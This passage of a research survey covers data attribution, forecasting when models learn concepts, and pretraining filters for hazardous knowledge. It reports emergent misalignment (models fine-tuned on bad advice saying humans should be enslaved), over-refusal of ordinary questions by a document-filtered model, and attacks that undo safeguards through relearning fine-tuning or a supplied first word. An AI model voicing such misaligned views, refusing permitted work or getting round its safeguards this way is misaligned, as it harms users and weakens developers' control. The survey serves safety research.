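They also tested whether these changes affect learning by quadrupling the weight of repeated patterns for 500 steps at a time in an even smaller model. Induction heads normally formed at about step 7,000. Extra weight in the first 1,500 steps delayed them or prevented stable ones from forming, while extra weight after step 4,000 made them form earlier, as early as step 5,000.

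A single score per document can't show how the document's effect on a concept changes during training. Suppose a document lowers the loss on a concept by 3 units early in training and raises it by 3 units later. A score summed over the whole run would be zero, even though the document may have determined when the model learned the concept. A score from the final checkpoint would reflect only the last stage. Forecasting when a concept will appear would require scores from the period just before it does.

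Counts have the same weakness, because they treat early and late exposures as equally helpful. That assumption held fairly well in the experiments with invented facts, but those facts were unrelated, whereas the dog, cat and sparrow share features. Fixed weights may therefore work better for isolated facts than for families of related concepts. But the evidence for reversals comes from very small networks, and nobody knows how large the reversals are in a model of ordinary size.

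### Tracing emergent misalignment

Safety researchers use attribution most directly to study emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on narrow bad data makes it misbehave much more broadly. For example, a model trained to write insecure code may start to say that humans should be enslaved. One explanation is that pretraining gives the model features for harmful characters, similar to persona vectors, and fine-tuning strengthens them.

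Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for the documents behind these features in four models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on subtly harmful advice about medicine, law or security, and found which features became more active. They then strengthened individual features in models trained only on good advice. In the largest model, strengthening one feature made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after training on bad advice.

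Next, they ranked a million web documents from Olmo 3's pretraining data by how strongly each activated the harmful features. The top documents included fan pages about villains, accounts of abuse and domination, and sarcastic political blogs. Many contained no harmful instructions, so a filter for dangerous content would probably leave them in.

Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably make the models misaligned, even after the researchers cleaned up the documents and paired them with matching questions. The highest rate of misaligned answers was 4.6%, in a model that also gave incoherent answers 32% of the time. Fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model wrote from the same documents had a clearer effect. The largest model then gave misaligned answers 10.4% of the time, compared with 4.0% when the questions and answers were based on random documents. The content of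 the documents therefore matters, but so does something about the format or the machine-written style.

Vetter and colleagues caution that the link between the documents and the features is only correlational. A villain's biography may activate a feature that the model learned from different text. The developers of the four models haven't released their pretraining data, so the researchers used Olmo 3's data as a proxy and don't know whether the models saw these pages. Testing whether such documents create the features would require adding or removing them during pretraining, which was beyond the researchers' computing budget.

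In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) give stronger evidence about cause, but only for fine-tuning. They trained an Olmo 3 7B model on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, after which about 45% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. They then used attribution to estimate how much each example contributed, removed a fifth of the examples and trained again, with 12 runs for each choice of which examples to remove.

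| Examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| A random fifth | about 45% |
| The most influential fifth | about 40% |
| The least influential fifth | almost 55% |

All the examples were bad advice, and every version of the data was the same size after removal, so counting examples would predict the same result for each version. A classifier that scores text for harmfulness did worse than attribution, and removing the examples it rated most harmful made no significant difference.

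Paulo and colleagues couldn't explain what made some examples more influential. Advice that was clearly wrong or overconfident tended to score higher, but choosing examples by those qualities had less effect than choosing them by attribution. The scores transferred only partly between models. For career advice, scores from some pairs of models were negatively correlated, whereas those from repeated runs of the same model correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. This makes it hard to forecast a new model's behaviour from scores calculated on an older one.

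### What is attribution for?

*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers should judge attribution by whether it improves decisions about pretraining data. A ranking of documents applies only to the training run it came from. But if researchers can identify what the influential documents have in common, they can select data for later runs by that property without recalculating attribution scores.

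The documents that contributed most in the past aren't necessarily the best to train on next. A model gains little from more text about something it already knows, and a document that was useless early on may help once the model has learned what the document depends on. Lee and colleagues' results support this. Matlin and colleagues therefore separate five questions that need different evidence.

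| Question | Evidence needed | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Which data contributed? | Attribution scores for a clearly stated change to the data | Whether the same data will help in future |
| What might explain it? | Inspection of the documents and of rival explanations | Whether the model really depends on that property |
| Does the pattern predict new results? | Predictions tested on results that played no part in forming them | Whether changing the data will have the predicted effect |
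| Does changing the data help? | A controlled comparison that includes side effects | Whether the explanation is right and works elsewhere |
| How does the data shape the model's workings? | A separately tested account linking data, representations and behaviour | Which data to choose next |

By this standard, Vetter and colleagues offer a possible explanation but haven't tested it in pretraining. Paulo and colleagues show that changing the data works, but they can't explain why.

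Matlin and colleagues' main example is a project on toxic language in a small Pythia model. Removing the 10% of documents that most influenced toxicity reduced it by at most 10%. Removing half reduced it by 33% but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. Suppressing selected tokens worked much better. The document scores did not separate toxic passages from harmless ones that shared common words with them, which fits Yu and colleagues' finding that the evidence lies in a few tokens.

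There is a good case against relying on attribution at all, because simple classifiers, or small trials with different data, may lead to the same decision with much less computation. Matlin and colleagues accept this as a fair test. They say their position fails if selection rules derived from attribution don't beat less computationally intensive methods on new data for the same total computing budget, including the computation used to discover the rules. They report no experiments of their own.

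Their standard also leaves out other reasons to use attribution. Sindlinger and colleagues mention finding the source of a model's errors and paying people whose work it learned from. Both depend on how a document affected the model, even if that document would be useless in the next training run.

Forecasting is closer to Matlin and colleagues' purpose, because both require a pattern that holds for a new model. The natural test would be whether influence scores from early checkpoints are better than a simple count at predicting when a concept will appear. None of these studies made that comparison.

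## How would one forecast a concept's arrival in a new training run?

The experiments on counts and thresholds are enough to sketch a way to forecast when a new model will learn something, but nobody seems to have tested it from start to finish. It applies mainly to facts, because it isn't clear what to count for humour or sycophancy. The unvalidated example below illustrates the method with a harmless relation, between dishes and their countries of origin.

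### A worked example

A developer plans to train a model with 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens, and wants to know when it will learn that goulash comes from Hungary, paella from Spain and so on. The developer first chooses a test and a pass mark. The safest choice is the test used to set the exposure thresholds in Merullo and colleagues' work on linear maps. The model passes when more than 90% of edits to its internal representation of a dish change the predicted country as intended. It may pass this test before it can reliably name the right country. At one stage of one model's training, 65% of such edits worked for a relation between foods and countries, but the model named the right country only 42% of the time, even with examples in the prompt.

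Next, the developer searches the planned data for sequences that contain both a dish and its country, and finds that the average pair comes up once every 50 million tokens. The thresholds are also averages over a relation's pairs: about 1,000 co-occurrences for a 7-billion-parameter model and 4,000 for a 1-billion-parameter one. The new model's size is in between, so the developer uses both figures and multiplies each by the gap between mentions:

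$$1{,}000\times 50\text{ million}=50\text{ billion tokens}$$

$$4{,}000\times 50\text{ million}=200\text{ billion tokens}$$

The forecast is that the model will learn the relation after 50 to 200 billion tokens of training. This assumes that the relation appears often enough for exposures to accumulate. One mention per 50 million tokens is well above the estimated minimum frequency for a model of this size, but one per 10 billion would be below it. For a relation that rare, the same multiplication gives 10 trillion tokens or more, but the model may never learn it.

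The count may be wrong. If the search missed half the mentions, the average pair actually comes up once every 25 million tokens, and the two dates move earlier, to 25 and 100 billion tokens. A developer who can't rule this out has to widen the range to 25 to 200 billion tokens, which makes the latest date eight times the earliest instead of four times.

However, the search used to measure the thresholds also missed some mentions, so an undercount in the new search skews the forecast only if the two searches missed different shares. If the earlier search missed half of the mentions and the new one misses none, the true thresholds are twice the measured ones, or 2,000 and 8,000, and the forecast is too early.

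| Mentions missed | Arrival if the threshold is 1,000 | Arrival if the threshold is 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The same share in both searches | 50 billion tokens | 200 billion tokens |
| Half in the new search only | 25 billion | 100 billion |
| Half in the earlier search only | 100 billion | 400 billion |

Using the same search method for both counts is therefore more important than finding every mention.

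Even the widest of these ranges leaves out other errors, such as the choice of threshold, and standard statistical formulas probably won't capture them. *Conformalized Scaling Laws*, by Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, shows that the usual confidence intervals are too narrow when researchers predict the loss of models trained with more computation than any they have measured. The formulas assume that the fitted curve has the right shape, which is in doubt here. It would be better to apply the whole procedure to relations in an existing model, record how far off each predicted date was, and use the spread of those errors as the range.

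Once training starts, the developer can use more frequent relations to correct the forecast. Suppose the average country and its currency appear together once every 20 million tokens, and the model first passes the test for currencies at 40 billion tokens. The model needed about 2,000 exposures, so the best estimate for dishes becomes 100 billion tokens. Testing much earlier would be riskier because Merullo and colleagues' first checkpoint was at 41 billion tokens, and their thresholds may not hold before then.

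### What could make the forecast wrong?

Text can teach a model a fact without using the words one would search for. A recipe may call goulash "the herdsmen's stew of the Great Plain", and a search for "goulash" and "Hungary" won't find it. An exact search can also find no match for text that the model can reproduce perfectly. *Train Once, Answer All* (Bordt and Pawelczyk, 2025) repeated an earlier experiment on this, and its model completed 74.4% of the test sequences word for word, although none had appeared verbatim in its training data.

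Gaber and colleagues found that facts transfer poorly between languages, so a developer who counts translations in full would forecast a concept's arrival too early. Synthetic text is harder to weigh because nobody has established how many rewritten mentions equal one original. Having a language model rewrite each web page five times may raise the number of mentions fivefold, but Bordt and Pawelczyk caution that machine-written paraphrases may be less informative than natural text.

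A single average rate can also be badly misleading when the data changes between stages. Suppose a relation comes up once every 3 billion tokens during 6 trillion tokens of pretraining, then once every 50 million during 100 billion tokens of mid-training on scientific text. Each stage supplies 2,000 exposures. If the model needs 3,000 to reach the threshold for learning the relation, the average rate over both stages predicts that this will happen after about 4.6 trillion tokens, well before the end of pretraining. Adding up the exposures stage by stage gives 6.05 trillion, halfway through mid-training. Hazardous knowledge could easily follow this pattern, because developers often add technical material late in training.

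Four passes over one document probably teach a model less than four different documents, because repetition raises the count without adding the varied wording that helped Allen-Zhu and Li's models answer questions. A few repeats may also have little effect by the end of training. When Bordt and Pawelczyk put benchmark questions and their answers into the training data, four copies of each raised the final score on those questions by only about one percentage point, while 144 copies raised it by 19.

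Models can also generalize beyond their training data. Bordt and Pawelczyk replaced 0.09% of their model's data with arithmetic puzzles that took at most ten steps to solve. The model then solved 7.2% of eleven-step puzzles, compared with 4.6% for a model without the extra data and 4.3% for random guessing. The gain is small, but counting the eleven-step puzzles added to the data would not have predicted it, since there were none. Similarly, counting passages about a particular weapon would miss what a model can infer from ordinary chemistry, so a forecast based on that count may give too late a date for the concept's arrival.

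Outsiders face a larger problem when the training data is secret. They can count terms in a public corpus and hope that the secret one is similar, or estimate frequencies from the model's internal representations. Those estimates are rough, especially for pairs of terms. A tenfold error in either direction turns a forecast of 50 billion tokens into a range from 5 to 500 billion. The estimates also require a finished model, so they can't help with a run that hasn't started.

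### Forecasting from smaller models instead

Developers can also forecast abilities without looking at what the data contains. They train a series of small models, fit a curve relating computation to loss (a scaling law), and extend it to a larger model. They then use a second curve to convert the predicted loss into a score on a benchmark, a standard test of some ability.

The second curve is the weaker part. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier project and found that scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 (39%). On the others, scores moved up and down, jumped suddenly, showed no trend or fell as models improved. The pattern also depended on the setup. Scores on one test of common sense rose and fell in one project's models but followed a clean curve in another's, although the two projects shared some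 training corpora.

*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports a more favourable result, predicting scores directly from the amount of computation rather than from the loss. For models with the same ratio of training tokens to parameters, a simple power law fitted the logarithm of accuracy well on several popular benchmarks. Both results can be right, since popular benchmarks may be easier to predict than tasks in general. A developer would still have to show that scores on a test of dangerous knowledge can be predicted in the same way.

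*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network, trained on public checkpoints, that predicts a model's future accuracy from its accuracy so far and its losses on individual tokens. The network doesn't assume that every task follows the same kind of curve. Its average error on 66 tasks was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for a standard S-shaped curve.

None of these methods helps much while every available model scores zero. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to solve this problem in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*. They used fine-tuning, which lets weaker models do a task that they can't yet do from a prompt. With more fine-tuning examples, even weaker models could succeed. They measured this shift for different numbers of examples, then extrapolated back to the handful that fit in a prompt. Using only 3-billion-parameter checkpoints, they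 predicted when larger models would rise above chance on four benchmarks. The predictions worked for models trained with up to about four times as much computation on two of the benchmarks, and about twice as much on the other two.

A newer method gives the model part of the answer. van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, showed models a worked solution with some of its words hidden, or cut off partway through. In another version, a stronger "teacher" model influenced each word of the answer. They fitted one curve to both the amount of help and the amount of computation:

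$$\text{accuracy}\approx L+(A-L)\,\sigma(\beta_1 C+\beta_2 H+\beta_3)$$

Here $C$ is the logarithm of the computation, $H$ is the amount of help, $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1, and $L$ and $A$ are the lowest and highest accuracy. The full version adds a floor for models that can't do the task at all. Setting $H$ to zero gives the forecast for an unaided model. Help and computation enter the formula in the same way, so the accuracy of small models with a lot of help is evidence about the accuracy of large models without help.

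The researchers tested this on Delphi, a family of open models trained with increasing amounts of computation. Without help, Delphi models scored close to zero on school mathematics problems until their training used about $10^{22}$ operations. The version with a teacher used models trained with at most $10^{20}$ operations to predict the score of a model trained with 1,000 times as many. Its prediction was within 3 percentage points of the actual score of 25.9%, while a standard curve was 13 points too low. Across several model families and three benchmarks, hints cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3. These models already existed, so the method has not yet been tested on an unknown result.

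| Method | What it needs | What counts could add |
|---|---|---|
| Extrapolating from loss or computation | Smaller models trained on similar data, and a task on which scores follow a trend | Warning that a change in the data will break the trend |
| *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* | Scores from earlier in the same run | A forecast before the run starts |
| Fine-tuning | Training examples for the ability | An estimate of how a different corpus would shift the date |
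| Hints | Worked solutions or a stronger model | Which answers depend on facts that are rare in the data |

The case for adding counts to a loss-based forecast is strongest when the training data changes. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) bases its approach on earlier evidence that models with the same loss have the same abilities, provided that they trained on the same data. Removing 1,000 passages about nerve agents from a corpus of trillions of tokens would hardly change the average loss, but it might keep the model from learning about them. A count of those passages would reflect the removal, but a forecast based on loss alone would hardly change.

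Snell and colleagues also compared two series of OpenLLaMA models that differed only in their training corpora. The second series rose above chance earlier on two benchmarks, even among models with the same loss on a separate set of web pages. Their method correctly predicted this order for the one benchmark they tried, but they had to fine-tune models from both series first. If a count of relevant passages could predict the same order, a developer could compare the corpora before training any models.

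Fine-tuning and hints are harder to use for dangerous abilities, because fine-tuning requires examples of the ability and hints require a correct solution or a model that can supply one. For nerve agent synthesis, the forecaster would have to write down the instructions that the developer wants to keep out of the model. Counting terms in the training data requires only a list of terms, though an expert still has to choose them.

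### Testing forecasts at low cost

The obvious test is to insert invented facts at known rates, predict when the model will learn each one, and then train the model. A separate run for every fact would be far too expensive, but several experiments can share one run. Bordt and Pawelczyk carried out ten unrelated experiments, on topics from memorisation to sabotage, while training a single 1.5-billion-parameter OLMo model on 210 billion tokens. The run took 15 days on one machine with eight processors.

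The experiments changed 1.8% of the training data but barely affected the model as a whole. On 10,000 benchmark questions unrelated to the experiments, it scored 55.15%, compared with 55.51% for a model trained without them. The researchers also repeated five earlier studies within the run and got broadly the same results.

A shared run gives misleading results if one experiment affects another. To check for this in advance, Bordt and Pawelczyk briefly trained an existing checkpoint on the data from one experiment, at a high dose of about 1% of the training text, and measured the outcomes of all the experiments. They repeated this for each experiment. The check can detect interference, since training on the answers to one science test raised scores on a related, harder test by 6.2 percentage points. It found none among the ten experiments, although it wasn't suitable for one of them. Invented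 facts about similar subjects would be more likely to interfere, so a forecasting test should spread them over unrelated topics.

Such a test would need very little of the training data. Suppose researchers invent ten relations with 20 pairs each, and each pair appears in a 100-token passage once every 50 million tokens. Over 210 billion tokens, there would be 840,000 of these passages, making up 0.04% of the text. The researchers could vary the rate between relations to check whether exposure thresholds correctly predict when the model learns each relation, and whether it never learns very rare ones. Repeating the run with smaller and larger models would show how the thresholds depend on model size.

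One of the ten experiments came close to this, but in reverse. Bordt and Pawelczyk adjusted how often paraphrases of four invented texts appeared in the training data so that the model would learn the texts by the end of training, rather than fixing the rate and waiting. Every 1,000 steps, a program measured the probability the model gave to the answers to questions about the texts, then inserted more or fewer paraphrases to keep that probability on a rising target. The final probability was 0.05 instead of the intended 0.08, and the model answered 25% of the questions correctly.

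This took 26 million tokens, or 6.5 million per text. If each paraphrase was 500 tokens long, the model saw each text about 13,000 times, far more than the thresholds of 1,000 to 4,000. This may be partly because the questions were very specific and the model had to answer them without examples. The program also inserted paraphrases from the start, and the model may have forgotten many of the early ones. Whatever the cause, a threshold measured with one test can be badly wrong for another.

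Researchers have already registered a forecast before a training run and scored it afterwards, but they were forecasting loss rather than a concept's arrival. According to Marin Community's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the page for one of the Delphi models, the developers predicted the largest model's final loss to within 0.2%, using 300 times less computation than the run. That model had 25 billion parameters and trained on 600 billion tokens. The standard curve's prediction of the same model's mathematics score was off by 13 points, so an accurate forecast of loss doesn't guarantee an accurate forecast of ability.

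No one appears to have made a comparable forecast of when a model will learn a particular fact or concept. To make one, researchers would have to publish the test, the counting method, the threshold and the error range before training. They should also publish a simple rival forecast, such as one that predicts the same date for every relation. Models learn many facts at similar times, so even a poor method could look accurate.

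## Can filtering delay or prevent dangerous knowledge?

Counts of dangerous passages can help developers forecast when a model will learn from them and decide which to remove. Developers filter data by deleting or masking chosen text before training, hoping the model will learn the dangerous knowledge much later or never. Whether this works depends mostly on the passages the filter misses.

### Small leaks matter

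Suppose a filter catches a share $r$ of the passages that state a hazardous fact. Under the count rule, the model then needs

$$\frac{1}{1-r}$$

times as much training text to reach the same number of exposures. A filter that catches 99% of the passages multiplies the training needed by 100. Improving a poor filter from 50% to 51% barely changes this factor, while improving a good one from 98% to 99% doubles it.

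Under the share rule, the same filter may prevent the model from learning the fact at all by pushing it below the lowest frequency the model can learn from. The table applies both rules to a relation whose terms appear together once every 50 million tokens, assuming the model needs 1,000 exposures. The minimum frequencies come from the rough estimates based on Gu and colleagues' power law.

| Passages caught | One left every | Text needed for 1,000 exposures | Share rule, 7 billion parameters | Share rule, 70 billion parameters |
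|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 million tokens | 50 billion tokens | learns | learns |
| 90% | 500 million | 500 billion | learns | learns |
| 99% | 5 billion | 5 trillion | probably learns | learns |
| 99.9% | 50 billion | 50 trillion | never learns | learns |
| 99.99% | 500 billion | 500 trillion | never learns | never learns |

With 99% filtering, a run as long as Olmo 3's would still include the 1,000 exposures, so the filter might only delay learning until late in training. With 99.9% filtering, the smaller model wouldn't learn the relation under either rule in any realistic run, but the larger model might if it needs fewer exposures.

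Filters catch documents devoted to a topic most easily, so the text they miss is more likely to be passing mentions, unusual wordings and translations. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists filtering across many languages as an unsolved problem. Since models transfer facts poorly between languages, a missed translation would mainly help someone who asks in that language.

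### Filtering out proxy knowledge of biological threats

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered data. They tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice biology benchmark that serves as a proxy for dangerous knowledge but is not itself dangerous.

The filter has two stages. The first checks each document for key terms that a language model extracted from 24,453 scientific documents accompanying the benchmark. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, over 90% of the total, go straight into the training data. In the second stage, a small classifier trained on about 198,000 labelled documents scores the rest and rejects those above a threshold. A stricter version skips the classifier and discards every document with two or more of the terms, which removed 8.4% of pretraining documents and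 9.4% of mid-training documents.

Each model was trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then 50 billion tokens of mid-training data. For the models trained on filtered data, a little of the data was repeated to reach the same total. Building and running the two-stage filter added at most 0.83% to the computation used for training.

Many WMDP-Bio questions are easy to guess. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version that hides the options and measures which answer the model gives the highest probability.

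| | No filter | Keywords only | Keywords only in pretraining, both stages in mid-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio, options shown | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| WMDP-Bio, options hidden | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| MMLU, a broad set of exam questions | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| Average of four general benchmarks | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

With the options hidden, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. With the options shown, they beat guessing by roughly half as much as the unfiltered model did. That could reflect leaked knowledge, or tricks for choosing between options that still worked after the cleaning. Filtering hardly reduced general ability. The higher average in the last column comes mostly from one reading test, so it is weak evidence that filtering improves a model.

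The experiment is strong evidence that filtering can keep a model from acquiring dangerous knowledge through 550 billion tokens of training. It doesn't show whether filtering prevents that learning or only delays it for a long time, because training stopped there and the researchers didn't measure how many relevant passages had leaked through the filter.

Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the abstract. A filtered model with a search tool might therefore find what it never learned, although the researchers point out that its user could run the same search. Circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal processing of hazardous text, blocked these answers until the researchers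 also fine-tuned the model on the topic.

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works better for precise knowledge, which comes from a small set of documents, than for tendencies such as toxicity. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly concludes that filtering seems to work better for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours.

### Measuring the delay

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, came closer to measuring how much learning a filter prevents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve knowledge of biology, the subject most closely related to it. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages.

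The study compared removing whole documents with removing individual tokens. Only about 23% of the documents contained no medical tokens, so a document filter must either miss many short medical passages or discard a lot of harmless text. In the documents that the study's document filter flagged, only half of the tokens were medical. A token filter can remove a phrase such as "insert the catheter" and keep the rest of the page.

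Loss masking, the milder version of token filtering, lets the model read medical tokens but doesn't train it to predict them. Removal, the stricter version, also replaces each medical token with a placeholder. In models with 521 million parameters, token filtering could reduce performance on medical text as much as document filtering did, with less harm to performance on biology.

To compare the filters across model sizes, Rathi and Radford calculated a compute slowdown. They first plotted how the loss of unfiltered models on medical text falls as training computation grows. For a filtered model trained with computation $C_f$, they then read off the computation $C_b$ at which an unfiltered model would have the same loss:

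$$L_{\text{unfiltered}}(C_b)=L_{\text{filtered}}(C_f),\qquad \text{slowdown}=\frac{C_f}{C_b}$$

For the largest model, the slowdown was about 30-fold with document filtering and more than 7,000-fold with token removal. Under the common rule of about 20 training tokens per parameter, training compute is proportional to the square of model size, so a 7,000-fold slowdown corresponds to a model about 84 times smaller.

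| Filter on the 1.8-billion-parameter model | Slowdown | Size of an equally good unfiltered model | Its training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 30 | 330 million parameters | 6.6 billion tokens |
| Tokens, with removal | 7,000 | 22 million parameters | 430 million tokens |

By this calculation, the filtered model predicts medical text no better than a tiny model trained on 430 million tokens, even though it trained on about 36 billion.

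This is the closest thing to a measured delay, because it expresses a filter's effect as an amount of training. It doesn't show when a model learns any particular fact, because it compares finished models of different sizes instead of checkpoints from one run. The filtered model would need more than 7,000 times as much computation to catch up, because its loss on medical text falls more slowly as training grows. If its loss curve were 80% as steep as the unfiltered model's on logarithmic scales, it would need about 64,000 times as much.

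The figure of 7,000 also needs some caution. It seems to rely on extrapolation, because a 22-million-parameter model is smaller than any in the reported range. Loss also exaggerates the effect of token filtering, because a model never trained to produce medical words will give them low probabilities whatever else it has learned. Rathi and Radford acknowledge this for masking.

They therefore tested the largest models with questions too. On two medical exams, models trained with either kind of filter scored near chance, while their scores on unrelated subjects held up. Token filtering did more damage to open-ended answers. When asked how to tell a cold from Covid, one model said that a cold is a lack of heat, usually below 10°C.

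The slowdown grew with model size for both filters, although under the count rule a filter that leaks a fixed share of passages should produce a roughly constant delay. Perhaps larger unfiltered models were learning rarer medical facts, which filtering had made too rare for the filtered models to learn. If so, the trend could reverse once models are large enough to learn from the passages the filters miss. Rathi and Radford raise this possibility and call for tests on models with more than 7 billion parameters.

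### When the filter's labels are wrong

Rathi and Radford had no ready-made labels for individual tokens, so they created them using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations into separate features. They found about 600 features related to medicine and labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that also activated medical features. Finally, they trained a small classifier on these labels and used it to filter the full corpus.

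This classifier disagreed with the labels on about 11% of tokens. When Rathi and Radford flipped some of its decisions at random, a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective, and each further increase had a smaller effect. The leak formula predicts this pattern, since doubling a 1% leak halves the delay and doubling it again removes only another quarter of the original delay.

A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by removing anything even slightly suspicious. In models of up to 521 million parameters, such aggressive filtering gave a better trade-off between removing medical knowledge and keeping other knowledge as the models grew. It also made the models worse at everything else, so it works best for a developer with plenty of spare text and computation.

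Token classifiers were also robust to weak training labels. When a large classifier was trained on labels from a much smaller one, the token classifier became more accurate than the smaller model, but the document classifier did not. This could help when expert labels for a hazard are scarce. But the original labels came from models far more capable than those being trained, and Rathi and Radford expect such a gap to be harder to find for frontier models.

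### Can someone train the knowledge back in?

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can continue training it on the missing topic. O'Brien and colleagues did this for 10,000 steps, using 305 million tokens of scientific text related to WMDP-Bio, and their filtered models still resisted relearning the topic. The post-training safeguards they tested failed after less than a tenth as much training. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text also quickly undid circuit breaking, but it didn't restore the filtered knowledge.

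The attack took about 17 hours on two processors, so computation is hardly an obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues think finding good training text may be one, since creating the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) found filtering much easier to undo. They removed the documents most related to medicine, which made up 20% of the tokens, from the training data of a model with about one billion parameters. After training on only 100,000 tokens of medical papers, about the length of a novel, the model predicted such papers as well as a model trained on unfiltered data.

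The two results don't necessarily conflict. Glarou and Jaggi measured loss on medical prose, which a model can lower by learning the style and vocabulary of journals without learning many facts. Their unfiltered model had trained on educational web pages, so it may have been easy to match. O'Brien and colleagues tested answers to specific questions. But whether the effect of filtering appears to survive further training depends on the test.

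Rathi and Radford's results are also less favourable to document filtering. For their largest models, undoing a document filter took only 1.5 times as many tokens as undoing RMU, an unlearning method applied after pretraining, while undoing token removal took 13 times as many as undoing RMU.

Glarou and Jaggi made recovery harder by using some of the removed documents as negative examples. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting these documents. This had little effect on the model's loss on general text. Recovery then took 2.09 million tokens, about 20 times as many as with filtering alone, but still only about 0.01% of the text used for pretraining.

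### Can a filtered model still respond well?

A model trained without data on a dangerous topic should still refuse to help with it instead of inventing an answer. The experiments with 4chan text suggest that filtering could make this refusal harder to train, since models trained on little toxic text were harder to steer away from producing it. To test whether the same applies to filtering knowledge, Rathi and Radford trained their largest models to refuse medical questions and answer all others.

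The model trained with token removal refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of other questions. The model trained with loss masking refused medical questions slightly less often than the unfiltered model. The document-filtered model did badly, refusing ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

Rathi and Radford suggest that, to recognise a filtered subject, the model only has to separate familiar words from unfamiliar ones. Toxicity is harder to recognise because toxic remarks often use ordinary words. Their explanation fits the finding that small token-filtered models could tell medical text from other text but struggled to tell neurology from infectious disease. A filtered model may therefore be able to refuse a whole subject but not to refuse only part of it.

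### Can a model work out dangerous answers from harmless text?

A perfect filter would still fail if a model could combine permitted facts into a forbidden answer. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested this with MedSafetyWorld, an artificial world in which invented relations link drugs to good or bad outcomes. Text is allowed to state that drug B leads to heart failure, because patients need to know about side effects. Only the reverse is harmful, when someone asks which drug would cause heart failure.

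Researchers trained models with 135 million parameters on about 2.5 billion tokens, with different parts of the data removed, and then taught the models to refuse harmful requests. All the models refused direct requests. The researchers then tried to get around the refusals by writing the first word of the model's answer or by fine-tuning the model on harmless data.

| Training data | Harmful answers after a supplied first word | Harmful answers after harmless fine-tuning |
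|---|---|---|
| Harmful direction removed | 30.6% | 43.2% |
| Harmful direction rewritten as a warning | 43.0% | 62.0% |
| All bad outcomes removed | near zero | near zero |
| Harmful direction removed, safety judgements added | 7.6% | 2.2% |

Models that had never seen training examples going from a bad outcome to a drug could still give harmful answers. They had learned to go from good outcomes to drugs, and had apparently applied the same skill to bad outcomes. Removing every mention of a bad outcome from the training data solved this, but lowered accuracy on safe questions from 73.5% to 53.9%.

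The result suggests that narrow filters can fail, but it is weaker evidence about broad ones. Every forbidden answer in the artificial world was an allowed fact stated in reverse, so the filter removed the wording but left the information. O'Brien and colleagues removed whole documents about their topic, which is closer to removing all the bad outcomes. They lost little by doing so because their target was a small part of the corpus, whereas bad outcomes were a large part of the artificial world.

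The filtering experiments on real text also suggest that small models can't easily fill such gaps. Rathi and Radford's models kept most of their biology knowledge but still scored near chance on medical exams. O'Brien and colleagues' models kept their general knowledge but did not recover the knowledge tested by WMDP-Bio. More capable models may be able to fill the gaps by reasoning for longer. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* lists as an open question whether unsafe abilities can emerge from data that has passed a filter.

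Li and colleagues propose inserting short judgements ("safe" or "unsafe") throughout the pretraining text so that a model learns to check its own output. The last row of the table shows the effect. The method also made a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on real web text much harder to attack, as long as the developer controlled how others fine-tuned and ran it. Without that control, harmful answers after hostile fine-tuning rose from 7% to 79.5%. Self-checking leaves the knowledge in the model, so it can't replace filtering for open-weight releases.

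### What developers report

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, report an experiment at Anthropic that used a classifier to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from training data. Models trained from scratch on the remaining text kept their useful abilities, while their accuracy above random guessing on a test of harmful knowledge fell by 33%.

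Developers' public descriptions of their 2026 models are much vaguer. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic mentions several cleaning and filtering methods, including removing duplicates. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI describes "rigorous filtering to maintain data quality and mitigate potential risks". OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has one sentence on filtering, which names only personal information as a target. It also attributes some of the model's better alignment to changes in the make-up of the pretraining data, without describing them.

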